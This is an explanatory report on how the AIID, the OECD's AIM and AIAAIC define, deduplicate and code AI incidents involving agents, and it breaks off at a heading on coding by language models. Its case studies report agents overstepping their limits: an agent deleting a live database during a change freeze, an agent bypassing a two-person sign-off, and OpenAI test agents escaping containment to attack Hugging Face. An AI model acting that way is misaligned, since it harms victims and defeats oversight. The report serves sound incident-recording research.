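# How AI incident databases classify and record incidents involving autonomous agents

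## The three databases and what they count as an incident

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system harmed somebody or nearly did. The idea comes from aviation, where authorities investigate crashes and publish their findings, and from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each catalogued software flaw a single number so that companies and governments know they are talking about the same flaw. Three general AI incident databases cover every industry and country: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the AIAAIC repository.

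The AIID's standard examples are a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a flash crash, and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested. Newer entries also involve AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a given goal by taking actions with some independence from the user, often through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. How well the three databases record such cases depends first on their criteria for including an incident, which differ more than the databases' similar names suggest.

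### Who runs them, and how large they are

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation that exists to advance it. Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher who helped to launch the database, is executive director, and Daniel Atherton is lead editor. The database launched publicly in late 2020. A graph in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) shows it growing from somewhat fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020 to slightly over 400 in December 2022. By 2024 it had passed 750. Its purpose, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), is to make similar incidents less likely to happen again.

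AIM belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member states. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its expert group on AI incidents initiated the monitor and develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM was already running in May 2024, when the OECD published the definitions it now uses. It is intended for policymakers who need evidence quickly, so it is automated. Software picks events out of the world's news every day, and language models sort them.

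AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started it in 2019, and it describes itself as an independent, public-interest resource. Its name reflects a wider scope than the other two databases have, since many algorithms and automated systems are not AI.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents fail the people who use or encounter them, counted 2,249 entries in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AIID, both on 17 June 2026. The AIID has grown since. Atherton (2026) reports 148 new incident IDs between the start of May and the end of July, the last of them number 1618. The latest ID number is not a count of incidents, because editors retire an ID when they merge a duplicate. Some of the 148 came from working through older reporting, so the growth does not track the pace of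 new harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were dated 10 November 2026, more than eight times AIAAIC's June figure.

These totals count entries. An entry is one case as a database stores it, and a report is a single article or document about that case, so one entry can rest on dozens of reports. The AIID calls an entry an "incident ID", and Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that a later article or lawsuit about the same event is normally another report, not a new incident. Adding the databases' totals together doesn't give a world total, because the same event may be counted twice, but using only one database would miss many events. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AIID entries that had "agent" in the title and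 found only six events in both.

### What each one collects

The AIID defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that editors record what sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. "Implicated" is roughly a but-for test, met if the specific harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the only or main cause. A near harm is a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm if something outside the system had not prevented it.

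The AIID puts a danger without an event in a separate class, called an issue. McGregor and colleagues introduced the class in 2022 because submissions that described no event had piled up in the review queue. One was a news story about researchers who fooled image classifiers by slightly changing street signs. Nobody had yet used the trick on a real car, so there was no incident to record, but discarding the story seemed wrong.

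The OECD draws its main line between actual and potential harm. Experts and government representatives deliberated for more than 18 months over the wording, as the OECD's *Name it to tame it* recounts, and they left national authorities room to decide which incidents to act on. An AI incident, in the result, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

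- injury or other harm to the health of one or more people;
- disruption to the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition with one change: the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident, but has not done so.

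In practice, AIM applies "plausibly" broadly. Its November 2026 listing labels as hazards a German official's forecast that AI may cost 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Norway's restrictions on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese optical components. None of these is something an AI system did to anyone. The AIID would presumably file them as issues or leave them out, because its editors start from a specific event, and a forecast is not one. This difference explains some of the gap in size between the two databases, and automation probably explains the rest. AIM's headline figure is also not a count of harms, because it adds incidents and hazards together.

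AIAAIC's second category, the controversy, also broadens what the database records. Wang and colleagues describe its entries as publicly reported cases in which a deployed system caused harm or drew public controversy. A system that draws controversy can therefore be recorded before anyone has shown that it caused harm.

The field has not adopted any one of the three databases' terms as standard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and adopted its own working definition, which counts near misses as incidents. Paeth and colleagues expected the OECD's term "hazard" to become dominant and planned to align the AIID's "issues" with it. Two years later, the AIID's October 2026 guide still calls the class "issue".

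### One payment, several verdicts

The differences are easier to see in an invented case where a firm lets an AI agent prepare payments to suppliers. The agent misreads an invoice and drafts a transfer of €40,000 to the wrong account. A clerk spots the mistake and cancels the transfer before any money moves.

By the OECD's wording this is a hazard. Nobody lost any property, but the error could plausibly have led to a loss.

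Whether the AIID counts the event as an incident depends on the clerk's role. For an event to be a near harm, whatever prevented the harm must be independent of the AI system, so a built-in safeguard that works as designed doesn't qualify. Atherton and McGregor count it as a near harm, and therefore an incident, if a bank employee steps in as the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. They usually don't if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A clerk who happened to glance at the screen resembles the bank employee. But if the firm set up the agent so that every payment waits for the clerk's approval, the clerk could count as part of the system, because the guide allows an "AI system" to include human operators and organisational workflows. On that reading, the clerk is a built-in safeguard working as designed, and the event is an issue or an ordinary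 product error, much as the guide treats an invented legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft.

Two careful editors could disagree about this case, and it is not an unusual one. Wang and colleagues write that people who deploy agents often have to choose between requiring approval of every step and letting the agent run and report at the end.

AIAAIC would have no harm to record, so it would include the case only as a controversy, and only if someone complained about it publicly. Most likely, none of the three databases would record the case, because they all depend on published accounts and a firm has little reason to publish a mistake that its own clerk caught.

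If the clerk had missed the error and the money had gone out, the definitions would agree that the event was an incident, because property was lost. It might still count as an incident if the money were recovered the next day. When Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task, AIM labelled the event an incident even though he later recovered the files.

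### What counts as an agent

Whether an entry involves an agent is a separate question from whether it is an incident, and the answers vary just as much. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, an OECD working paper of February 2026 defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt when inputs and contexts change. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. A thermostat or a basic autonomous vehicle can run without a person but cannot reason about goals.

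Wang and colleagues define an agent more loosely, as any AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it somewhat autonomously, and acts towards goals the user has specified. Their definition doesn't require tools or adaptation. They also treat being an agent as a matter of degree, because they wanted to compare the same failure at low and high autonomy, with the low end as a baseline. Their collection therefore includes the 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist, an Alexa speaker that played loud music at two in the morning, and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance. It also includes clearer examples of agents, such as the Replit coding agent that deleted a founder's live database in July 2025 during an explicit freeze on changes.

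That choice makes sense for their question, but it would make less sense for someone counting agent incidents.

The AIID's own label, "AI agent systems", is stricter. Atherton and McGregor reserve it for cases where the evidence shows consequential, multi-step execution through tools, permissions, delegated authority or external systems. A system doesn't qualify just because it has access to a tool or a company markets it as an "agent". The payment agent above might not qualify, since it drafted a transfer but never executed it.

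The definition of "agent" affects every later count. Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from the two repositories, before removing duplicates, and ended with 695 agent incidents, or about 19 percent. They coded autonomy as low in 453 of those, meaning that a person directed the work or was involved each time the system contributed. A researcher who reserved the word "agent" for the other 242 would report about 6 percent from the same records. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, so a rise from 6 to 19 percent between two studies could come entirely from a change in definition. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the records contain what people published and not how many agents were in use.

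Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a cut-off altogether. They list four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between;
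- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

The closest match to autonomy in their scheme is directness of impact. A factory robot can score high on directness without being much of an agent, because it only does one task in the factory.

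The degree of autonomy, the time to detection and the causal chain matter more in an agent incident than in most software faults. The degree of autonomy affects who could have stepped in. The journalist talking to Bing could close the window, whereas the founder using Replit's agent learned of the deletion only once it was complete. Time to detection, the interval between a harmful action and someone noticing it, affects how far an error spreads. Wang and colleagues cite a faulty access check, written by an agent from the app-building company Lovable, that went out unnoticed in more than 170 apps. The causal chain, the sequence of human and machine conditions and actions that led to the harm, shows what anyone could fix. Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours after inheriting an engineer's elevated access and bypassing a two-person sign-off,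 so blaming the AI alone would leave out part of the cause. Chan and colleagues expect increasingly agentic systems to cause systemic and delayed harms, which are harder to analyse than immediate ones because each action may look inconsequential while the sum is destructive, long-lasting and hard to fix. They say automated decision-making already shows similar "diffuse and long-term harms", and give the example of a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. That algorithm is a pricing tool and not an agent in the sense used here, and the paper, from early 2023, anticipates harms rather than measuring them, so it supports asking about delay and cause but doesn't show how often agents do harm in this way.

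## How an event becomes an entry

Each of the three databases has its own procedure for turning published accounts into entries. An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful example because it is unclear whether it was one event or several.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production infrastructure. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been running in an internal test of hacking ability. Early accounts described one or two rogue agents. That changed on 26 August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI released its own report the same day. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI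 had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, according to METR (2026), the AI research institute where two of the three investigators work. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### The two databases that people edit

Anyone can submit a case to the AIID by filling in a form about a single article or document. Submitters enter its link, title, authors, publication date and full text, and say whether they think it describes an incident or only an issue. They also enter the existing incident number if they know the event is already in the database, or leave that field blank if they are sure it is new. Atherton and McGregor tell submitters who are unsure to leave the decision to editorial review.

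The source becomes a report, and the editor then creates or updates the incident ID it supports. Before opening a new ID, the editor checks the case against the AIID's definition of an incident and searches the existing records by system name, place, case name and any distinctive phrase in the source. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. The editor shouldn't rely on a source's headline to determine where the incident begins and ends.

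Most of the guide's counting rules cover what happens when more sources arrive. A later article, lawsuit or regulator's response normally goes under the existing incident ID. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator investigates the obstruction months later, the database still has one incident, with one more report or response attached. A separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm can become a "variant" of the known incident.

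The AI Incident Database's record of the attack, *Incident 1604*, follows these rules closely. An early copy of the record had three reports, and a later copy has twelve under the same incident number. The twelve include Hugging Face's disclosure, two statements from OpenAI, a Reuters story about a victim at a second company, and a New York Times article about employees whose warnings OpenAI had ignored. The editor added later developments as dated notes, the last of them for 25 September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of what the agents had done.

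AIAAIC also relies on people. Wang and colleagues call it a curated repository, in which each entry summarises a case and links to the media reports it draws on. This is broadly similar to the AIID's method. AIAAIC's editors must also decide when two stories describe the same case, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how they do it. Web searches found no AIAAIC entry on the Hugging Face attack, though one may exist.

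### AIM's pipeline

AIM uses software for all of these decisions. According to the OECD, it has turned news events into entries in five steps since November 2024.

1. Event Registry, a news monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report on the same happening. AIM retrieves the groups that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
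2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, filters out groups that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. It works from Event Registry's summary of each group. GPT-4o, a larger model, then sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify each article separately from its own text, and the most common label wins. If GPT-4o called an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If no article comes out as either, the event is dropped as unrelated.
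4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the entry's title, summary and descriptive fields from three of the articles.
5. AIM compares the new summary with the summaries it already holds. It represents each one as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text's meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity between two lists *a* and *b*: their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the texts. o3-mini reads the ten closest matches and decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, AIM creates a new entry.

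All three models come from OpenAI, so if the OECD still runs the pipeline this way, OpenAI's software sorted the news about OpenAI's agents. That is an odd arrangement for a monitor of AI harm, though nothing in the entries suggests favouritism.

The OECD's methodology page gives two different figures for AIM's daily output and doesn't explain the difference. A summary table lists about 1,000 AI events a day as input and around 10 incidents or hazards, or 1 percent, as output. According to a note below the table, AIM detects 30 a day on average. Thirty entries a day since November 2024 would come to more than 20,000 by autumn 2026, but AIM's published total is about 18,935, including older cases. So 30 can't be the average number of separate entries over the whole period. It may describe a recent, busier stretch or count detections before the grouping step, or one of the figures may be out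 of date.

The attack on Hugging Face went through this pipeline again and again. The OECD's site has at least ten AIM entries that concern it, all from 2026:

- 20 July: *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, which doesn't name OpenAI
- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, which adds OpenAI's role
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, which adds the FBI's involvement
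- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, which adds four more platforms
- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, which adds a victim at a second technology company
- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, on OpenAI's wider internal inquiry
- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, on how the agents worked together
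- 19 August: *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, on a two-week pause at OpenAI
- 23 August: *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, on an inquiry by the state of Alabama
- 6 September: *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, which adds a programming site that the agents had taken over

Ten is a minimum, and the OECD may have merged some of these entries since. The entries are separate partly because AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. But the four-day limit doesn't explain the first two entries, which are a day apart, or two others that share a date. In those cases, the grouping step either missed the match or rejected it, probably because it compares summaries, and the summaries changed along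 with the story. The 20 July summary describes an unnamed agent and a data breach, while the 21 July summary is about OpenAI models cheating on a test.

Under the AIID's rules, OpenAI's pause and Alabama's inquiry would be responses to the attack, because the attack prompted both. AIM recorded each as a new incident.

AIM also makes the opposite mistake of combining separate events into one entry. The entry of 23 August combines cases involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and the entry of 6 September combines the attack on Hugging Face with the separate takeover of the German site, where agents posted more than 18,000 messages. Dividing AIM's total by an average number of duplicates therefore doesn't give the number of events.

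AIM also labels the same event inconsistently. It had labelled the break-in an incident five times before the OECD entry of 31 July, where it labelled it a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred yet". The summary of that entry nevertheless reports breaches at Hugging Face and Modal. The models classify the text they receive, and an article about an ongoing investigation may read as though the harm has not happened yet.

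### One entry or many

The attack could count as one incident, because the agents belonged to one company and shared a target, or as one incident per victim. Each of the 700 agents could also count as an incident, or each event in the attacker's action log, of which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000.

If a database counted each agent as an incident, its total would have jumped from one or two to about 700 on 26 August, when the investigators published, although nobody suffered any new harm that day. The number of agents helps explain how the attack worked, but it is a poor unit for counting incidents because one agent or hundreds could cause the same damage.

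Counting victims is easier to defend, and the AIID's rules can allow it. Atherton and McGregor let a smaller event within a campaign have its own ID, linked to the campaign as a related incident, if it has its own date, victim or consequence that a researcher might want to find. The break-in at the Modal Labs customer could qualify. The guide also says editors should not create a record for every post, image, transaction or target, which would rule out 700 entries.

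The AIID often puts many occurrences into one record. For example, its page on the Hugging Face attack links to a single entry covering 53 instances of OpenAI agents reportedly posting ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts. The practice predates agents. Paeth and colleagues cite an entry on a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and explain that reports often group such crashes without the details an editor would need to separate them. By contrast, an agent that reportedly tried to delete one person's emails has its own entry, which the AIID lists beside Incident 1604 on its page for developers of agent systems. In a simple count, each entry counts as one incident, however many occurrences it covers.

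One entry naming several victims seems the most sensible way to record the attack itself. It keeps the evidence together and still lets researchers count the victims, which would be much harder with ten overlapping entries.

The AIID normally excludes benchmark failures and model errors that "remain inside testing". These agents were under test, but they reached another company's working systems, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The AIID lists OpenAI as both the system's developer and its deployer, although the agents were running in an internal evaluation and not in a product. In effect, it treats the evaluation as real-world use of the system.

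The OECD reaches the same conclusion more directly, because its definition covers harm from the development of an AI system as well as from its use. According to AIM's entry of 21 July, a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack. The entry classifies the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure, which is a poor fit for a site that hosts AI models. The previous day's entry classifies it as harm to property, which fits better. If the agents had escaped but reached nobody, the event would be a hazard under the OECD's wording. The AIID could classify it as a near harm if something independent of the system had stopped them.

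An agent that escapes a test is harder to classify under the criteria of Wang and colleagues, who included only failures of deployed agents. They copied the two databases on 17 June, before the attack, so their study doesn't cover it. Anyone who repeats the study will have to decide whether an agent under test counts as deployed once it has broken into somebody else's servers.

### Finding the agent cases

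Researchers who want only the agent cases have to search for them, and many relevant entries don't mention an agent in their titles, so Wang and colleagues combined several kinds of search. They extracted product names from AIAAIC's "system name" field, checked more than 400 products by hand, and kept the 98 that met their definition of an agent, along with the incidents involving them. They also added every entry that the repositories had tagged "agentic" and every entry with "agent" or "bot" in its title.

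This gave 979 candidates from the 3,754 records. Wang and colleagues removed 29 duplicates, which left 641 entries from AIAAIC and 309 from the AIID, and compared each entry with its sources. They excluded 255, more than a quarter, that a keyword search alone would have counted. In 135 of those, the system wasn't an agent by their definition or there was no deployed system. In 52, the agent had caused no failure or harm, and in 68 the problem arose outside the interaction between the agent and people, for example in a dispute over training data. That left the 695 cases. Two of the researchers independently screened the same 50 candidates and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect).

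The searches also missed cases. Wang and colleagues applied the same criteria to a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the searches had not retrieved, and found that 23 of them (8.2 percent) were agent incidents. If that rate holds for all 2,775, the searches missed about 230 cases, with a plausible range of roughly 150 to 330 for a sample of this size. The total in the two databases would then be nearer 900 than 700, even after allowing for a few duplicates. The missed cases matter little for the study's own aim of finding out what kinds of failure occur, since all 23 fitted categories the researchers already had, but they matter much more when 695 is quoted as the number of agent incidents.

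The two databases also hold mostly different cases. Among entries with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC has 20 and the AIID has 16, but only six events appear in both, so together they cover 30 events. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. The AIID has 6 of AIAAIC's 20 events, or 30 percent. If it also has 30 percent of all published events, its 16 entries would imply a total of about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), with more than 20 missing from both databases.

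That estimate is very rough. It assumes that the two sets of editors find cases independently, but they probably notice the same prominent stories, which would make the real number higher. The real number could also be lower, because the comparison would miss a match if an event had "agent" in its title in one database and "chatbot" in the other. Among all 979 candidates, the researchers found an even smaller overlap of 29 duplicates, or about 3 percent of the distinct entries. Either the databases share very little outside the obvious agent stories, or comparing titles and descriptions missed some duplicates, in which case the 695 cases include a few events twice.

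The AIID's label for agent systems makes relevant entries easier to find, but changes in labeling affect the counts. Atherton and McGregor list "AI agent systems" among the terms they expanded in the guide's October 2026 version, and they don't require editors to tag older entries. The number of tagged entries could therefore rise over time because tagging improved. Merging two labels can also change a count without any new incident, so the guide advises researchers to record the date of the database copy they used.

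*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that research across the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM is hard to compare because of conflicting definitions. Shared definitions would help, but they wouldn't be enough. The attack on Hugging Face is classed as an incident in both the AIID and AIM, yet it appears once in the AIID and at least six times in AIM for July alone. Anyone who publishes a count of agent incidents needs to give the database, the date of the copy used, the definition of an agent, the search terms and the rule for merging reports. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a higher count reflects more events or seven weeks of news coverage of the same one.

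## Which fields an entry carries and who fills them in

Researchers can filter and count entries only by what a database stores in fields, the fixed slots for information such as the date or the developer. An entry on the Replit agent may describe how it ignored a freeze on changes, but only in its written description. Unless a field also records that behavior, someone who wants every case where an agent ignored such an instruction has to read the descriptions one by one.

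Each database has a core set of fields that its own editors or software fill in. The AIID also displays codes from taxonomies, which are sets of fields and permitted values with rules for choosing the values. Outside groups contribute these codes, which cover only some of the incidents.

### The core fields

An AIID editor writes a title, a date and a short description, then fills in three fields for the people and organisations involved. The "alleged developer" built or supplied the system, and the "alleged deployer" chose, operated or authorised it. The third field lists the "alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties". A fourth, "implicated systems", holds the product, model or general class of system.

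All four fields use one registry of names. A company, a court, a group of victims and a chatbot can each have a record there, and the editor indicates the role of each by choosing which field to put its name in. Atherton and McGregor explain that a product belongs under implicated systems and its maker under developer. They also want editors to add a general class beside a specific name where the evidence supports one, so that a search can find similar systems from different companies.

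In agent cases, a count based on the deployer field mixes misuse with malfunction. The typical deployers that Atherton and McGregor list include attackers as well as employers, schools and law firms. A criminal who points a coding agent at a hospital's servers would therefore appear as a deployer, and so would a firm whose own agent wipes its database.

AIM uses o3-mini to fill in an entry's fields from three articles, each from a different outlet. The OECD ranks each outlet by its standing in its own country, to balance popularity against geographical spread. The model fills in the fields only once, when AIM adds the entry, so AIM's July entries on the Hugging Face attack reflect what journalists knew in July, whereas the AIID's editor kept updating its record of the attack.

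*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) described AIM as having 27 fields, including harm type, severity, affected stakeholders, industry, country and date. Entries also include a short passage, which the OECD marks "[AI generated]", on why the event counts as an AI incident. It lets readers who disagree with the classification see the reasoning behind it. The AIID's nearest equivalent is an optional editor's note, meant for choices that a later editor couldn't easily reconstruct.

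AIAAIC keeps its repository in a Google spreadsheet. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, list its columns as of September 2024:

- ID, headline and type of entry
- when the system came out and when the event occurred
- country and sector
- deployer, developer and system name
- technology and purpose
- media trigger, issue and transparency
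- harms
- description and links

The transparency column reflects AIAAIC's interests. Through its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC seeks cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. Submitters must give an email address, a real name and a brief description. AIAAIC's editors presumably fill in much of the rest.

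Only premium members could see AIAAIC's harm columns, according to the cover sheet of a 2024 copy of the database. Other visitors could look up which company's system was involved and in which sector, but not what kind of harm AIAAIC had recorded.

The table below compares the three databases with the OECD's common reporting framework, a template for incident reports described at the end of this section. "Every entry" means the database's own editors or software normally fill in the field. "Some" means an outside taxonomy supplies it for part of the collection. Agarwal and Nene don't separate AIAAIC's compulsory columns from its optional ones, so for AIAAIC the table shows only whether a column existed. A dash means the field is missing from the published lists. For AIM, a dash is weaker evidence that the field doesn't exist, because Perset and colleagues don't name all 27 fields.

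| Information | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC (September 2024) | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Every entry | Every entry | Column | Mandatory |
| Description | Every entry | Every entry | Column | Mandatory |
| Sources | Every entry | Every entry | Column | Mandatory |
| Date | Every entry | Every entry | Column | Optional |
| Country | Some (CSET) | Every entry | Column | Optional |
| Sector | Some (CSET) | Every entry | Column | Optional |
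| Developer and deployer | Every entry | – | Two columns | Optional |
| Harmed party | Every entry | Every entry | – | Optional |
| System name | New entries, if known | – | Column | Optional |
| Technology or task | Some (GMF) | – | Two columns | Optional |
| Type of harm | Some (CSET) | Every entry | Members only | Mandatory |
| Severity | On a separate site | Every entry | – | Mandatory |
| Autonomy level | Some (CSET) | – | – | Optional |
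| AI's part in causing the harm | Some (GMF, MIT) | – | – | Mandatory |
| Label for agents | Under implicated systems | Topic tags at most | "Agentic" tag | – |

Agarwal and Nene criticise both the AIID and AIAAIC for having no fields for severity, root cause or software version. The criticism is fair for the core fields, but their comparison leaves out the taxonomies that give some AIID incidents a sector, location or cause. The missing version number is a problem for agents because a company can replace the model behind an agent without changing the product's name, so two entries under the same name may concern systems that behave quite differently.

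### AIAAIC's harms taxonomy

AIAAIC's older categories had become hard to manage by 2023, partly because generative AI and emotion recognition had brought new kinds of harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents their replacement. Pownall, AIAAIC's founder, is a co-author.

More than 25 volunteers answered an open call and met at least every two weeks from June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of the repository, read earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts to comment on a draft. Then they tested the draft on real AIAAIC entries with an annotation tool they had built. When members classified a case differently, the group discussed the definitions and adjusted them, repeating this over many weeks. The resulting taxonomy has nine broad categories and 69 subcategories,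 and the group wrote it for the general public as well as policymakers.

This method is good for finding unclear definitions, but it is a weaker test of whether other people would apply them the same way. The volunteers had shaped the definitions themselves, so their agreement may partly reflect their meetings. A stronger test would give new coders the written definitions and new cases. Having so many subcategories also leaves few cases to compare once a researcher splits them by year or type of system. AIAAIC held about 1,500 cases at the time, or roughly 22 per subcategory if they were spread evenly.

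AIAAIC had apparently not switched to the nine categories by September 2024. The columns Agarwal and Nene list still divide harms into external ones (individual, societal and environmental) and internal ones, such as financial or legal damage to the organisation involved.

Both versions describe the harm people suffered, not how the system acted. A chatbot that recommends a ruinous investment and an agent that makes one could receive the same harm code.

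### The label for agents

Both the AIID and AIAAIC tag some entries as "agentic", but neither has a dedicated yes-or-no field for agents.

In the AIID, the tag is a record in the shared registry, and editors add it under implicated systems. The guide calls it "AI agent systems", but the registry also has a page called *Agentic AI system*. That page lists incident 1263, which involves a Chinese state-linked operator and has 34 reports. Searches should cover both names, at least until editors merge them. Merging needs care because editors can't undo it through the ordinary interface.

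The guide dates from 1 October 2026, but Wang and colleagues were already using "agentic" tags in the copies they took in June. Tags added before the guide may follow a looser rule than its requirement of multi-step execution.

The AIID's editors also use the word "agentic" outside the database's fields. In a roundup of the incidents added between February and April, they report a "pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents" in a breakdown by type of harm (AI Incident Database, 2026). The categories overlap, so one incident can count in several. In the database itself, the label describes the system involved, so the two counts may not match. "Agentic" is also an odd type of harm, since it doesn't describe what happened to the victim.

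AIAAIC's September 2024 list has no column for agents, so its agent tag is probably a value in another column, most likely technology. It is unclear when AIAAIC began using the tag or what rule its editors apply.

### Coding by people

According to its *List of taxonomies*, the AI Incident Database (AIID) displays three outside taxonomies: one from CSET, one called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each taxonomy's contributors are responsible for it, not the AIID. Perset and colleagues count 70 fields in CSET's taxonomy and 18 in GMF, which covers what a system was for, which technology it used and how it failed.

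CSET began in 2021 with a first edition of its codes, which its researchers applied to about 100 incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes how a year of annotation helped refine the definitions for a second edition. The early codes could make the AIID look more complete than it was. A 2022 comparison, *Why We Need to Know More*, lists "level of autonomy" and "nature of end user" among the AIID's fields. These probably came from CSET's first edition, in which case both fields were blank for most incidents.

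The second edition starts with the question of whether the incident involved AI harm, which the AIID's editors don't ask in the same form. CSET counts an incident as AI harm only if an entity experienced actual or potential harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. A direct link is a clear chain of events in which the AI's own functioning contributed to the harm, and the harm would not have occurred without it. It isn't enough for AI to be part of a larger system that caused harm.

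Many incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) do not meet CSET's definition. The sector chart on the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists 82 incidents under information and communication, 59 of which meet the definition. Across all sectors, the chart's counts add up to 268 annotated incidents, of which 174, or about 65 percent, meet it.

CSET also separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or a loss of income, from intangible harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation. Hoffmann and Frase made this distinction because people agree more readily about harm they can observe. A violent video may harm a child who doesn't cry, and nobody can verify the harm afterwards. Some agent incidents would be hard to classify. A database has no material form, but if an agent deletes one, the cost of rebuilding it is a financial loss.

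Other fields would suit agents well. CSET's annotators recorded whether the developer or the user was testing the system, and whether the test took place in controlled or operational conditions. These fields would help describe the Hugging Face attack, because the AIID's core fields don't show that OpenAI was testing the agents. But the test was supposed to stay isolated and ended on another company's servers, so its conditions weren't clearly controlled or operational.

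Two CSET annotators classified every incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection of incidents again before publication. The page of charts describes these checks but gives no agreement figure. The AI Incident Database has a public page for one annotator's codes, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. With a matching set from the second annotator, an outsider could calculate the agreement between them (kappa) for each field to see which ones people code reliably.

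Annotating incidents this way takes a lot of work. From June 2022 to June 2024, CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents, less than a fifth of the AIID's total two years later. If both annotators filled in all 70 fields for each incident, they would have made about 42,000 judgements before anyone reviewed them.

The end date matters more than the share because CSET's autonomy field is empty for the recent incidents where it would be most useful. The Replit deletion came a year after CSET stopped, and the attack on Hugging Face came a year after that.

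The AI Incident Database (AIID) prefers taxonomies whose creators have already applied them to the relevant incidents and will keep applying them to new ones, according to its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (May 2025). Few groups could do this if people had to do all the classification by hand.

### Coding by a language model

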